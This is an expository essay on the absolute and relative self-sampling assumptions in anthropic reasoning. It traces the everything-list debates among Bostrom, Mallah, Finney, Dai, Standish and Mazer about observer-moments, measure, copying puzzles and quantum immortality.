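# The absolute and relative self-sampling assumptions (ASSA and RSSA) in anthropic reasoning

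## What the two assumptions say and where they came from

The absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA) and the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA) are two rules in anthropic reasoning, the part of philosophy and probability that deals with evidence about one's own place in the world. Both are used to work out what you should expect to experience in a world that may contain many observers, many copies of you, or many branches in which different things happen to you. Under the ASSA, you treat your present experience as a random draw from all experiences. Under the RSSA, you take your present experience as given and assign probabilities only to the experiences that could follow it.

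The distinction emerged in 1999 on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible worlds exist, so much of the early literature is email, often bad-tempered and full of acronyms. The ideas are fairly simple, and most of them developed from one principle.

### Sampling observers, and then moments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption (SSA). *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) states that observers "should reason as if they were a random sample" from all the observers in their reference class. Suppose the world is a dungeon with one prisoner in each of a hundred cells, and that ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. You wake up in one of them and cannot see the outside. With nothing else to go on, you should be 90% confident that your cell is blue. You set your confidence as if a lottery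 had decided where you woke up, but you don't have to believe that one did.

But you can also be unsure which part of your life you are in. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book on anthropic bias, Bostrom (2002) therefore divides each observer's life into observer-moments, brief stretches of experience, and applies the same rule to those. He calls this the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA). In his example, Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists, spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, forgetting everything as he goes. At any time, he should think he is twice as likely to be in Room 1 as in Room 2, because twice as many of his moments happen there. The moments can last five seconds or an hour, so long as they are all equally long and fine-grained enough for the problem.

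The reference class is the set from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn, and it starts to matter when the hypotheses you are comparing differ in how many observers exist. In Bostrom's simplest case, a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it creates one man, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Everyone knows the set-up and spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on. You look in the mirror and see that your beard is black, and the problem is to work out the probability of heads.

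If we count one moment per man per hour and put all the moments in a single reference class, then on tails there are two moments, and in one of them a man knows that his beard is black, so the probability of being in such a moment is 1/2. On heads there is one such moment out of four, so the probability is 1/4. Bayes' rule then puts heads at 1/3. If we instead put the moment of looking in the mirror in a class by itself, everyone in that class sees a black beard however the coin fell, so seeing one is no evidence about the coin, and heads stays at 1/2. Bostrom argues that rationality permits the narrower class. He wants it because the shift to 1/3 has the same form as the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that there will not be very many people after us.

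Both sides of the later dispute also needed the idea of measure, the weight that a theory assigns to an observer-moment or a world. This weight need not be a simple count, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, shows why. *The Many-Worlds FAQ* describes the wavefunction, the mathematical object from which physicists compute the chances of different outcomes, as having an "observer-independent" reality. In this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch with its own version of the experimenter. If a measurement has a 90% chance of one result and a 10% chance of the other, counting the two branches would suggest even odds. To get the 90% back, you have to weight each branch by the squared size of its part of the wavefunction, and on the list "measure" often meant this weight.

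People on the list used "measure" in different senses. For Jacques Mallah, then a graduate student and the list's most persistent defender of the absolute rule, it meant the amount of consciousness, which he took to be proportional to the number of times a computation runs. He compared it to the painted area of a surface, where a single point counts for nothing and only areas can be compared. In *Re: zombie wives*, Mallah (1999) explained that if there are infinitely many copies of Bob, you can call Bob's measure 1, and someone with twice as many copies then has measure 2, since only the ratio is meaningful. In the same thread, Russell Standish (1999), who ran a computing centre at the University of New South Wales, warned that people were using "measure" for unrelated things. He thought the RSSA most likely used the quantum weight rather than a count of distinct conscious states, since the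 count would grow exponentially with time.

### From Bostrom's message to the digits of pi

Bostrom introduced the SSA to the list on 13 April 1999. He wrote that it already underlay many of the discussions there, and that he had found some odd consequences of it, which seemed to include backwards causation and psychokinesis. In one of his cases, Adam and Eve resolve to have a child, and so found the human race, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If Adam reasons as if he were a random sample from all humans, he should think it very improbable that he is one of the first two out of billions, and so he should expect the deer to appear.

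A week later, in an exchange with Mallah on 20 April 1999, Bostrom agreed that Adam might not get this result if all quantum outcomes occur, as the many-worlds interpretation holds. He added that this presupposed a version of many-worlds that still gives the usual quantum probabilities when combined with self-sampling, and that finding one was "not trivial". Much of the later debate between the two camps was about the issues he raised here.

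The move from observers to moments followed in a post of 18 May 1999, *Re: QTI, SSI*. The archived copy lacks the sender's name. Two weeks afterwards, though, the programmer Wei Dai credited the "Strong SSA" to "Hal and Nick", and since the post discusses Nick Bostrom in the third person, its author was Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer who wrote often on the list. (The vocabulary was a little older. On another mailing list, Bostrom (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, had asked Dai in early April how he could define a "total measure of observer-instants" if the universe is infinite.)

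Finney objected that the SSA implicitly brings in personal identity, because calling yourself a random sample from all observers treats your whole life as one item. He proposed instead that at each instant you regard yourself as a fresh draw from all instants of observation. Your memories are part of the instant, but they don't tie its probability to that of the instant you remember. If you sit on a bomb, press the button, and it fails to go off, your present moment may have a much lower probability than the one just before you pressed. If a machine makes a hundred identical copies of you, the moment afterwards may have a much higher probability than the one before. This is very nearly the ASSA, a name that appeared three months later.

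Dai thought the Strong SSA was necessary even for ordinary reasoning. On 1 June he reported that he had asked the program Mathematica for pi and got 3.14159, and he claimed that he was entitled to believe the answer because of the Strong SSA. Finney (1999), in *Re: practical reasoning and strong SSA*, was puzzled, because the case looked to him like a standard use of Bayes' theorem. On his account, one gives the sixth digit a one-in-ten chance of being 9, notes that Mathematica seldom makes mistakes, and updates.

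Dai (1999), replying the same day, pointed out that he had no direct knowledge of what Mathematica outputs. He knew only that he was reading "3.14159", and to use that fact he needed the probability that *he* would be reading it if pi began some other way. He took that probability to be the share of all observer-moments that consist of reading this display. The share is minuscule on any hypothesis about pi, since hardly anyone is reading Mathematica output, but it is far smaller if the display is wrong. The ratio between the shares on two hypotheses determines how strongly his reading favours one over the other.

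Finney replied on 4 June that you already know that you are you, here and now, so it doesn't matter whether you might have been somebody else. He suggested sampling only from observers whose mental state is identical to yours, which leaves "no chance" that you are "a tentacled alien on alpha centauri". As a reductio, he added that one could just as well adopt an "extra strong" SSA that samples from every subsystem of every universe, including rocks, and get the same answer about pi. If the size of the class makes no difference, the Strong SSA can't be what supports the calculation.

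Dai had two replies, which Finney quoted on 7 June. First, if everyone in the reference set has the same mental state, they all have the same observations, and he no longer saw how the reasoning could work. Second, including rocks does make a difference in other cases. Suppose some mathematical statement, if true, implies that the universe contains more conscious beings. Your being conscious is evidence for the statement only if the reference set includes rocks. Dai noticed that including rocks leads conscious beings to the same conclusions as adding the self-indication assumption (SIA), the principle that your existence favours theories with more observers, and that either one neutralises the doomsday argument.

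Finney accepted the description and asked what the problem was. Everyone in the set sees the same display, but pi has that value in only some worlds.

Dai's first reply seems to have been the stronger one. If the class holds only people who are reading "3.14159", then the chance that a member of it reads "3.14159" is 1, whatever pi is. Restricting the class in this way stops the bearded man in front of his mirror from learning about the coin, and it would stop Dai from learning about pi, so long as somebody somewhere sees the display either way. Finney can still get the right answer by comparing how many such readers there are in each kind of world. But pi doesn't vary from world to world, so his "worlds" have to be hypotheses, and favouring the hypothesis with more readers is much like reasoning with the SIA. Finney's instinct to start from what you already know about yourself still survived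 as half of the RSSA, though it lacked any account of the next moment.

### Two names and two camps

The question of time arose from a puzzle about copying, which Dai first posed in February 1998 and Christopher Maloney (1999) revived in early August in *Re: predictions*. A woman watches a coin toss, and if it lands heads, a machine then duplicates her. How likely is it that she will remember heads afterwards? If a hundred people go through the experiment, about fifty see heads. After the copying there are about 150 people, and about 100 of them remember heads, which suggests 2/3. But she had a 1/2 chance of seeing heads and won't forget what she saw, which suggests 1/2. Maloney observed that if self-sampling is "at work at every instant", the probability has to jump from 1/2 to 2/3 while she does nothing but remember.

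Finney could accept the jump. He said the rule that memories carry their probability with them comes from common experience, and nobody has experience with copying machines. They tested it on a bet that costs her $15 on tails and pays $10 on heads, which is worth taking if the probability of heads is 2/3 but not if it is 1/2. Finney called it a good bet if each copy collects the $10 after the duplication. Maloney did not see why she should care about a copy's winnings, since she would *be* only one of the two.

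The names "ASSA" and "RSSA" were both in use on the list by 27 August 1999, though it is unclear who coined them. Jesse Mazer (2004), in *Re: Request for a glossary of acronyms*, later gave perhaps the plainest statement of the difference. The ASSA concerns a "probability-of-being", the chance that your current observer-moment is a particular one in the first place, while the RSSA concerns a "probability-of-becoming", the chance that your next experience will be a particular one, given the one you are having now.

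The "SS" in ASSA and RSSA can stand for "self-sampling" or "self-selection", with no difference in meaning. George Levy (1999), in *Re: Summary*, spelled it out as "Self Sampling". Bostrom had also written of "observer self-selection" in a message of April 1999, and *UDASSA*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong about a later theory built on the ASSA, expands the name as "Absolute Self Selection Assumption".

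Mallah, the absolute camp's main advocate, said he used the acronyms only because others insisted on them. He called the ASSA "a tautology and not an assumption" and the RSSA "an error". Standish took "tautology" to mean a redundant phrase, and the two men argued over dictionary definitions in early September 1999. Mallah meant that the ASSA is necessarily true, and he explained why in a post of 22 September. Suppose 1,000 observers each see ten coins. Nothing about observer number 463 is random. If nine of his coins show tails, he guesses that most observers see mostly tails, and a survey of all 1,000 would show whether he is right. For Mallah, a probability is just a proportion in that survey. The proportions may be a matter of definition, but number 463 also has to assume that he is fairly typical before his own coins tell him anything about the rest, so the ASSA still seems to involve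 an assumption.

Mallah thought the RSSA's "error" was to link one moment to the next. Maloney (1999) admitted in *Re: zombie wives* that he needed some "identity function" to determine which later moments continue this one, and that nobody had specified it. Without one, he thought, "all is lost", because physics consists of predicting future observations from past experience. Mallah replied on 30 August that we have no access to past experiences, only to our present memories, and that brains and computers will go on making decisions whether or not anyone supplies an identity function.

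Standish and Levy sided with Maloney. That September, Levy described the ASSA as the plain probability and the RSSA as the conditional probability "given the self". A relativist therefore renormalises, so that the chance that you exist, given that you exist, is one. Levy also listed his probable allies, but said he might have them wrong. In an exchange with Mazer in February 2004, he compared belief in an absolute distribution over observer-moments to belief in an absolute frame of reference in space. Mazer wanted to keep both measures and hoped that each would help determine the other. Mallah had always held that the two rules contradict each other.

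Bostrom did not take a side in the dispute. When he told the list about his doctoral thesis in 2000, Mallah complained that it did not discuss the "two long-opposed camps", and added that he had always read Everett as the first supporter of the ASSA. Standish (2000), in *Re: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, tried to reconcile the two rules by treating both as cases of Bostrom's SSSA with different reference classes. He said the ASSA's class is all the moments of one individual's life, and the RSSA's is the set of future moments adjacent to the present one. On that reading, the rules answer different questions, and people disagree only because they pose the questions badly.

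The ASSA fits Bostrom's strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) better than the RSSA does, though Standish had to narrow the ASSA to make it fit. Mallah saw no justification for excluding any observer-moment, one's own or anyone else's, from the reference class. His version of the ASSA is the SSSA with the widest possible reference class and with observer-moments weighted by measure rather than counted. The RSSA is harder to fit because Bostrom's rule treats your present moment as the random sample, whereas the RSSA holds the present moment fixed and samples the next. The RSSA also can't assign a probability to the first moment of a life, because that moment has no predecessor. Standish conceded this in a 2005 exchange with Mazer and fell back on the ordinary SSA, applied to births, for that case.

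## How each assumption computes a probability, and when they agree

By October 1999 Mallah had explained the absolute rule to the everything-list many times, and he set it down as a pair of formulas, which Standish quoted in his reply of 26 October. The probability that an observation has some characteristic X is

P(X) = (measure of observations with X) / (total measure)

and the probability that it also has characteristic Y, given that it has X, is

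P(Y|X) = (measure of observations with both X and Y) / (measure of observations with X)

Mallah told Standish to take this as the definition of the ASSA. To use it, you need a theory of which observer-moments exist and how much measure each one has, and the rest of the calculation is division.

In an example from Mallah (2009), *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, Bob measures the spin of a particle and sees "up", but he doesn't know which of two settings the apparatus had. One setting puts 90% of Bob's measure in branches where he sees "up", and the other puts only 10% there. If he initially thought the settings equally likely, he should now be 90% confident in the setting that favours "up". Mallah justifies this on the grounds that such reasoning will give the right answer for most of Bob's measure. He calls the results "effective probabilities".

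Time has no special role in these formulas, since a clock reading is just another characteristic of an observation. Where durations matter, Mallah multiplies the number of minds by the subjective time for which they are conscious. A mind on a fast computer therefore has more measure per hour of clock time than the same mind on a slow one.

The probability depends heavily on what X includes. Mallah compared his chance of seeing himself at a great age with his chance of seeing another man, Joe Schmoe, at a great age. His X was that he is Jack Mallah and that both men can see both ages, and he concluded that the two chances are equal. Standish reduced X to "being Jack Mallah" and called the rest irrelevant. Symmetry then guarantees only that Jack is as likely to see an old Joe as Joe is to see an old Jack. Mallah and Standish each seem to have been right about their own X. When Jack and Joe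 are both present and looking at each other, swapping them changes nothing, but Jack also has many moments when Joe isn't there.

### What the relative rule needs in addition

The RSSA uses a transition probability:

P(next = B | now = A)

This looks like Mallah's second formula, but no single moment is both A and B. Maloney met this problem when he wrote the probability that a woman remembers heads at a later time, given that she remembers heads at an earlier one. He admitted that the expression, read strictly, equals zero, because the same time can't be both the earlier and the later one. It makes sense only with the identity function he had been unable to specify.

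Maloney was working from a formula by the physicist Max Tegmark that multiplies three probabilities. The first is the probability that you are at a certain location (a particular observer, in a particular universe, at a particular time), given what you perceive now. The second is the probability of going from there to some later location, and the third is the probability of having the perception in question at that later location. The formula adds up these products for all pairs of locations. The second factor expresses the RSSA. Tegmark's version of it keeps you in the same universe and advances the time by the right amount, but doesn't specify the probability of becoming a particular observer. Mallah said he did not understand that part. If the observer label picks out one observer who has both perceptions, there is nothing to be uncertain about, and if copying is possible, the label doesn't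 pick out just one.

Youness Ayaita later suggested on the list that memory could link one moment to the next. When you ask "What will I experience next?", Ayaita argued, "I" restricts the candidates to moments with your sense of who you are, and "next" restricts them further, to moments whose latest memory is of asking the question. The moment you wake from a years-long coma therefore counts as a successor, but the moment after an accident that destroys your memory does not. On this account the RSSA becomes a case of Mallah's second formula after all, with X as "remembers having just asked". This is probably the simplest successor rule on offer, but it implies that an amnesiac's first experience after losing their memory is not anyone's next experience.

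The rule also needs weights for the successors. Standish took them from the Born rule, the squared-size weighting of quantum branches. You let the state containing A evolve for the given time and see how much of the result overlaps with B, and the squared size of the overlap is the weight. (The formula in his message leaves out the squaring.)

Philosophers have needed the same two ingredients to say how beliefs should change when a person splits. *Belief update across fission* (Schwarz 2015) describes Fred, who goes to sleep on a planet whose two moons are named Monday and Tuesday. Overnight a machine destroys his body. It recreates him only on Monday if a fair coin lands heads, and on both moons if it lands tails. If every successor inherited the full probability of the Fred it came from, heads-Monday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday would each get 1/2, for a total of 3/2. Schwarz therefore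 divides the probability of a moment among its successors, on the principle that "you can't bequeath more than you own". With an even split, heads-Monday gets 1/2 and the two tails cases get 1/4 each.

Schwarz allows uneven splits too, and for the many-worlds interpretation he sets the shares equal to the branch weights from the Born rule. He doubts that anyone has justified this choice, either as a basic norm of rationality or by an argument from decision theory, but the calculation is the same wherever the weights come from.

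### Where the answers coincide

The two rules agree in an ordinary quantum measurement. If one result has a branch weight of 90% and the other 10%, both rules give those probabilities. The absolute rule uses all the moments in which you remember making the measurement, and 90% of their measure is in moments with the first result. The relative rule starts from the moment before the measurement and weights its successors 90% and 10%. As Mallah pointed out, the total squared size of the branches stays constant over time. As long as nobody is born or dies, measure and probability remain proportional, so it is easy to treat them as the same thing.

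In January 2000 Levy proposed that the RSSA gives the first-person probability and the ASSA gives the third-person one. For example, a scientist shuts a cat in a box with a vial of cyanide that has a 50% chance of breaking. If the scientist repeats the experiment many times, about half the cats die, but a cat that keeps records of its own experiments finds that it survives every time.

Levy's other example was a flight from New York to Los Angeles, with a 0.001 chance of a crash and a 0.001 chance of a hijacking to Havana. For someone on the ground, the chance that the plane reaches Los Angeles is 0.999 × 0.999, or 0.998001. For a passenger, he set the chance of a crash to zero, which leaves 0.001 for Havana and 0.999 for Los Angeles.

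Mallah had just called the RSSA "a category error", so he was unlikely to accept it as the passenger's view of his own rule. He didn't need to, because the absolute formula also gives 0.001 and 0.999 if X includes "being a passenger after the flight", since dead passengers make no observations. Mallah later described the same effect for someone who risks death in a quantum experiment. The total measure falls, which lowers the denominator and raises the probabilities of the surviving branches until they add up to one, even though the measure of those branches hasn't risen. Both rules can therefore be applied to survivors alone over a single step, so Levy's contrast doesn't separate them, and doing so requires at least two steps.

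### A coin toss followed by a death

In August 1999, Maloney described a two-step case. A woman tosses a coin and looks at it. If it landed heads, a machine then kills her with probability 1/2. Suppose every outcome occurs in some branch.

After she has looked at the coin but before the machine acts, half of her measure is in moments when she remembers heads and half is in moments when she remembers tails. After the machine acts, the heads moments have a measure of 1/4 and the tails moments still have 1/2. The share of heads among the later moments is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3.

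The relative rule computes the probability one step at a time. If she has seen heads and then experiences anything at all, she will remember heads, so the transition probability from heads to heads is 1. Maloney could not see how it could be anything but 1, "or at least as near as dammit". The transition probability from tails to heads is 0, so the probability that she ends up remembering heads is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

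Mallah accepted that she should expect 1/2 at the earlier time and 1/3 at the later one, "but only if she's alive then". He thought asking about the transition from one to the other was meaningful only in the sense that the same running computation might produce both observations.

But the relative rule gives 1/2 only if we renormalise over the survivors at each step. If we treat the moment before the toss as the present and the moments after the danger as its immediate successors, those successors have weights of 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Renormalising once then gives 1/3, the same as the absolute rule. So a relativist has to fix the length of the time step, because it affects the answer here, whereas Bostrom could let observer-moments last five seconds or an hour without changing his answers. The natural choice is the shortest interval she can notice, which gives 1/2 because she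 sees the coin before the danger comes. If the toss and the danger fell within one such interval, the answer would be 1/3, so a very short delay could change what she ought to expect.

Schwarz also has to choose what counts as "next", and he allows it to be quite far in the future as long as no relevant evidence is lost in between. If the person has no future in some possibility, he adds a dummy successor that the person's next piece of evidence will rule out. Suppose we do the same in Maloney's case, where the woman survives in only some branches. The 1/4 probability assigned to her death stays in the calculation until she finds herself alive, and only then do we remove it. The answer is 1/3 however we divide up the time. It becomes 1/2 if we redistribute a dead branch's probability only among the survivors who share its immediate past, instead of among everyone who is still alive.

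### Copies of copies

In 2011, Wei Dai described a parallel case involving copying. A machine copies you at time 0 and copies the copy at time 1, so three people exist at time 2. If their moments have equal absolute weights, the original gets 1/3 of the probability. If you split the probability evenly at each copying, the original gets 1/2 and the two copies get 1/4 each.

Dai argued that an absolute distribution over observer-moments doesn't determine whether you should anticipate being the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3. Anyone who wakes up at time 2 without knowing which of the three people they are can use 1/3. But you are asking at time 0, and the distribution doesn't link your present moment to any of theirs. On the pure absolute view, Dai wrote, there is no such thing as remaining yourself or becoming your copy, and you just make your choices using the distribution. Mallah holds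 much the same view.

Physics does not seem to supply the missing number. In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) imagine a machine that duplicates an agent called Freya. One copy wakes up in a blue room and the other in a green one. Freya might wonder beforehand which colour she will see, but an outside observer will see one copy in each room whatever happens. Any probability that Freya assigns to green is therefore consistent with every prediction of classical physics that outsiders can check.

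Jones and Müller then add two assumptions. The first is that you should be indifferent between being any of your copies. The second is that if several copies are about to go through the same procedure independently, being told which copy you are shouldn't change what you expect from it. From these they derive that the probability of an outcome is proportional to its ordinary chance multiplied by the number of copies who see it. In their example, Freya and her friend Wigner go to sleep in a laboratory and a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, a machine duplicates Freya but not Wigner. Freya should give tails a probability of 1/3, or 1/(M + 1) if heads leaves M copies of her in total. Wigner has the same information but should give tails 1/2.

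On Schwarz's even split, Freya would also give tails 1/2. That removes the disagreement with Wigner, but Schwarz points out that the even split has its own odd consequence. Suppose that Fred's successor on Monday tosses the coin that decides whether there will be a Fred on Tuesday. He knows it is Monday, so he drops the 1/4 assigned to tails-Tuesday. That leaves 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so he should be 2/3 confident that a fair coin he hasn't yet tossed will land heads. If the three cases had started at 1/3 each, as on Jones and Müller's formula, he would have ended up at 1/2.

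Both schemes concern what a person who splits should expect, and they disagree because they weight the successors differently. So the RSSA doesn't by itself give 1/2. With weights that count copies, it gives the same answer as the ASSA.

### Mazer's water tanks

Mazer hoped to avoid this by making the two kinds of probability depend on each other. In early 2004 he suggested that a copy who is going to be copied many more times already has a higher absolute measure, because more future moments reinforce it. He compared this to the way Google ranks a web page by the rank of the pages that link to it. In Dai's case, the copy might then have a weight of 2/3 as soon as it exists, and splitting step by step would give the original 1/3, in agreement with the absolute rule. The drawback is that your chances at the first copying would depend on whether someone presses the button again later.

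A few days afterwards Mazer stated a condition that the two distributions should meet. Pick a moment A at random using the absolute distribution, and then pick its successor B using the transition probabilities from A. The chance of getting any particular B should be the same as if you had picked it directly from the absolute distribution. If we write π for the absolute probabilities, this means that for every moment B

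π(B) = Σ π(A) P(B|A)

where the sum runs over every moment A that could come before.

In June 2005 Mazer compared observer-moments to water tanks, in a message that Standish quoted in full. The amount of water in each tank represents that moment's absolute measure, and each tank constantly pumps water into others in proportion to the transition probabilities. In most arrangements the water levels rise and fall, which would mean that a moment's absolute probability changes over time. Mazer found this implausible for a multiverse that has no time outside it. The levels stay constant only if each tank takes in water as fast as it pumps it out. Mazer noted that this requires the absolute probabilities to form an eigenvector of the transition matrix with eigenvalue 1.

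Suppose there are just three moments, young, middle and old, with absolute weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the following transition probabilities.

| Now | Next is young | Next is middle | Next is old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young (4/7) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Middle (2/7) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Old (1/7) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Young receives 2/7 from itself, 1/7 from middle and 1/7 from old, for a total of 4/7. Middle receives half of young's 4/7, which is 2/7, and old receives half of middle's 2/7, which is 1/7. All three values are unchanged, so the condition holds.

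If the last row is changed so that old leads only to old, then old receives 1/7 from middle and 1/7 from itself, twice its starting weight, and the condition fails. Only weights that put everything on old would satisfy it. If young moments keep most of the measure and nobody's experience ever ends, some old people must become young again and forget their lives. Mazer accepted this and called it "immortality with amnesia".

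Maloney's coin also fails the test. The heads moment before the danger transfers all its weight, 1/2, to the heads moment after it, but the later moment's absolute weight is only 1/4. When copying adds to the total measure, the copies instead have more weight than they receive. An ordinary measurement passes the test because its branches divide the existing weight.

Finney asked where the transition probabilities come from, especially if your copies might be in the past or in distant universes. Mazer proposed multiplying the absolute probability of the later moment by its "similarity" to the earlier one, which a future theory of consciousness would define. On this proposal, a conversation with a talking white rabbit is unlikely to come next, even though it might be quite similar to your present experience, because such moments have very little absolute measure. He substituted this product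 into his condition, obtained as many equations as there are moments, and hoped that they would have a single solution.

His algebra seems to contain a mistake. His equations ensure that the transition probabilities *out of* each moment add up to one. The condition on what flows *into* each moment gives a second set of equations, with the arrows reversed. If similarity is symmetric, the two sets are the same, but then as much probability flows from middle age to youth as from youth to middle age, and "next" has no direction. If similarity isn't symmetric, as you would expect when later moments remember earlier ones, the absolute probabilities have to satisfy both sets at once, and there may be no solution.

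### Standish's reply

Standish agreed that an absolute measure and a relative measure can exist side by side. But he argued that the ASSA and the RSSA are principles about which measure you should treat your own moment as drawn from, and that these principles conflict "even if both absolute and relative measures are compatible". Two days later he gave the example of a moment you have already lived through. The absolute rule gives it a positive probability, while the relative rule gives it zero because it can't be your next moment.

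Mazer thought the conflict would disappear if you used the ASSA only for your current moment and the RSSA only for the next one. A moment of Mazer's life and a moment of Standish's might have equal absolute measure, but given what Mazer is experiencing now, his next moment is much more likely to be one of his own. In the three-moment example, someone who knows they are in the middle moment should give old a probability of 1/2, and someone who doesn't know which moment they are in should give it 1/7. These probabilities are compatible because they are based on different information. Mazer's proposal seems consistent to that extent, but it requires his condition to hold and both sides to accept that the other rule has a legitimate use.

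Some relativists would not accept that. Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, supposed that an observer's measure on Monday is a trillion times what it is on Sunday or Tuesday, and asked what difference this could make to the observer. He doesn't get stuck in Monday, and time doesn't slow down. People had told Papaioannou that the observer is much more likely to find himself alive on Monday, but Papaioannou could not see what that meant, since Monday lasts only 24 hours. The claim would matter to an observer who had lost track of the date. Under the absolute rule, he should bet on Monday at enormous odds, while anyone who agreed with Papaioannou would presumably treat the three days as equally likely.

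Standish's version of the RSSA uses the absolute measure only to draw the birth moment, and transition probabilities govern the moments after that. Mazer replied that a pure relativist could refuse to compare birth moments at all. He added that if no stream of consciousness ever ends and the water levels stay constant, none can begin.

The birth-moment version can still assign a weight to every later moment. You multiply the transition probabilities along each history that leads from a birth to that moment, then add the products if there are several histories. Standish noted in a July 2000 message that several histories lead to the same moment if the person has forgotten something. If Maloney's woman starts with a weight of 1 and we renormalise at each step, her moments after the danger still have a total weight of 1, half of it on moments where the coin landed heads. Mallah gives them a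 total weight of 3/4, because death removes a quarter of the original weight.

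## Quantum immortality and the doomsday argument under each assumption

James Higgo (1998), in *Quantum Theory of Immortality*, asked the everything-list whether the many-worlds interpretation implies that we are immortal. He started from a thought experiment by Tegmark in which a gun measures a particle's spin at each pull of the trigger, then either fires or only clicks, with equal chances. The experimenter tests it on a sandbag and hears a random mixture of bangs and clicks. Then she puts her head in front of the barrel for ten more pulls. If there is only one world, she will almost certainly die. If all quantum outcomes occur, there is a branch with ten clicks, and Tegmark argued that she should be certain of hearing them, because she hears nothing in the other branches.

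In the quantum suicide thought experiment, each pull of the trigger either kills the experimenter or produces a harmless click, with equal probability. The branch with ten clicks has (1/2)^10, or 1/1024, of the measure she started with, so under the ASSA her moments after the tenth pull are about a thousandth as common as her moments before the first. Under the RSSA, her next moment is drawn only from her successors, all of whom are alive, so her chance of surviving all ten pulls is 1. Under both assumptions, anyone who remembers the tenth pull remembers ten clicks. The dispute is about whether she has lost anything in the other branches.

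Higgo extended the argument from the gun to every other danger. He imagined a motorcyclist who has a 50% chance of overtaking a car, depending on whether a calcium ion in his brain reaches its target. Overtaking would kill him. Onlookers see a crash in half of the universes, but the motorcyclist always finds that he has stayed behind the car. Higgo admitted that this generalisation was the most tentative part of his theory.

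### Killing 50 of 100 copies

Mallah replied the same day that your total measure falls by a factor exactly equal to your apparent chance of survival. For practical purposes, he wrote, it is as if there were 100 copies of you "and I go out and kill 50", so you have a 50% chance of being one of those killed.

Finney answered in *Re: Quantum Theory of Immortality* that if the 100 copies are identical, you are still alive, because only one consciousness was ever running in the 100 brains. He imagined a conscious AI program running in lockstep on 100 computers, 50 of which someone then shuts down, and thought the AI would feel nothing. To support this, he imagined connecting every point in each computer's circuits to the matching points in the others, which makes them one computer with a lot of redundancy. Removing half of that redundancy surely makes no difference to the AI. If the wires are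 variable resistors, you can move smoothly from connected computers to separate ones, and it seems unreasonable that one consciousness should become 100 at some particular resistance.

The argument is good evidence that the AI wouldn't notice, but Mallah can accept that. He published his paper against quantum immortality in February 2009. Until then he had criticised the idea only on mailing lists, because he feared spreading an idea that people might act on. Standish (2009), in *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah*, criticised the paper within days, and Mallah returned to the list to defend it. He said that measure affects how common an observation is, "not what it feels like". So we can't tell from how the survivors feel whether the loss of the other copies matters.

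Mallah considers a version of the quantum suicide experiment in which the shots take several minutes to kill. During those minutes some copies of the experimenter are unharmed and others are dying, and running the experiment was obviously a bad idea. Once the dying copies are dead, the survivors are in the same physical state as if the deaths had been instant, so Mallah concludes that instant death is no better. A relativist can reply that the slow version is worse because it contains minutes of dying. Neither side claims that the survivors benefit from the other deaths. They disagree about whether the absence of further experience is bad for the person who pulled the trigger.

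A better objection to Finney is that a theory needs some way to make a 90% branch count for more than a 10% branch. When Brent Meeker, another list member, argued in the 2009 thread that extra copies don't add to the measure of a computation, Mallah asked how he would then explain the Born rule. Meeker replied that the rule gives probabilities conditional on the present state, and that we renormalise after each measurement. This is the relativist's position, and it is coherent. Weights determine the probabilities of what comes next, but there is no fact about how much of you exists. Finney did not stay with this position, since his sampling rule of May 1999 gave extra probability to moments with many copies.

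### When the relative rule gives immortality

The RSSA implies immortality only if every moment has at least one successor and death is not one of the outcomes that receive a share of the probability. Mazer (2001), in *Conditional probability & continuity of consciousness*, pointed out that you could reject the second condition and still believe that consciousness really flows from one moment to the next. He suggested that any moment has some chance of leading to a "null observer-moment", which is death. If the null moment gets probability 1/2 at each pull of the trigger, the experimenter's chance of hearing ten clicks is 1/1024 under the RSSA too.

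A proponent of the RSSA therefore needs a reason to exclude the null moment. In 2009 Mazer asked whether a mind is certain to have a next experience whenever a suitable brain state exists somewhere, or whether its experience can just end. He thought the answer might depend on laws connecting brains to experience, in addition to the laws of physics. Quantum mechanics gives the branches and their weights, but it doesn't determine whether a branch without you in it counts as one of your futures.

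The first condition is easier to defend. Quentin Anciaux, another relativist on the list, argued that the measure of your future never falls to exactly zero, so there is always a successor, and a version of you a thousand years old is certain to exist. Mallah agreed that the measure never reaches zero, but he thought such survivors mattered no more than the equally rare observations in which "you are king of the demons". They were describing the same multiverse but disagreed about whether it was enough that the survivors exist or whether their number mattered.

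Tegmark accepted the gun argument but not immortality. Most deaths are gradual, and he expected his awareness to fade as his brain cells gave out, until the end was "sort of like when an amoeba croaks". Mallah objected that a fading copy in one branch does not diminish a fully conscious copy in another. This is true of their measure, but under the RSSA the successors share a fixed total probability. If barely conscious moments count as successors and have most of the weight, you should expect to fade. Tegmark's views therefore seem consistent, although they imply very different expectations for a quick death and a slow one.

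### The argument from age

Mallah's main argument against immortality uses your present age as evidence. If you live forever and your measure doesn't fall, your observations after a normal lifespan have infinitely more total measure than those within it, so the probability of finding yourself at a normal age is zero. Since you do find yourself at a normal age, Bayes' rule implies that you should reject the immortality hypothesis. Tegmark had seen the same difficulty, and wrote that if the immortality argument were flawless, "I should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet".

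The ASSA counts almost as strongly against a very long afterlife as against an infinite one. If 80 ordinary years came before eight million more at full measure, only about one moment in 100,000 would be ordinary.

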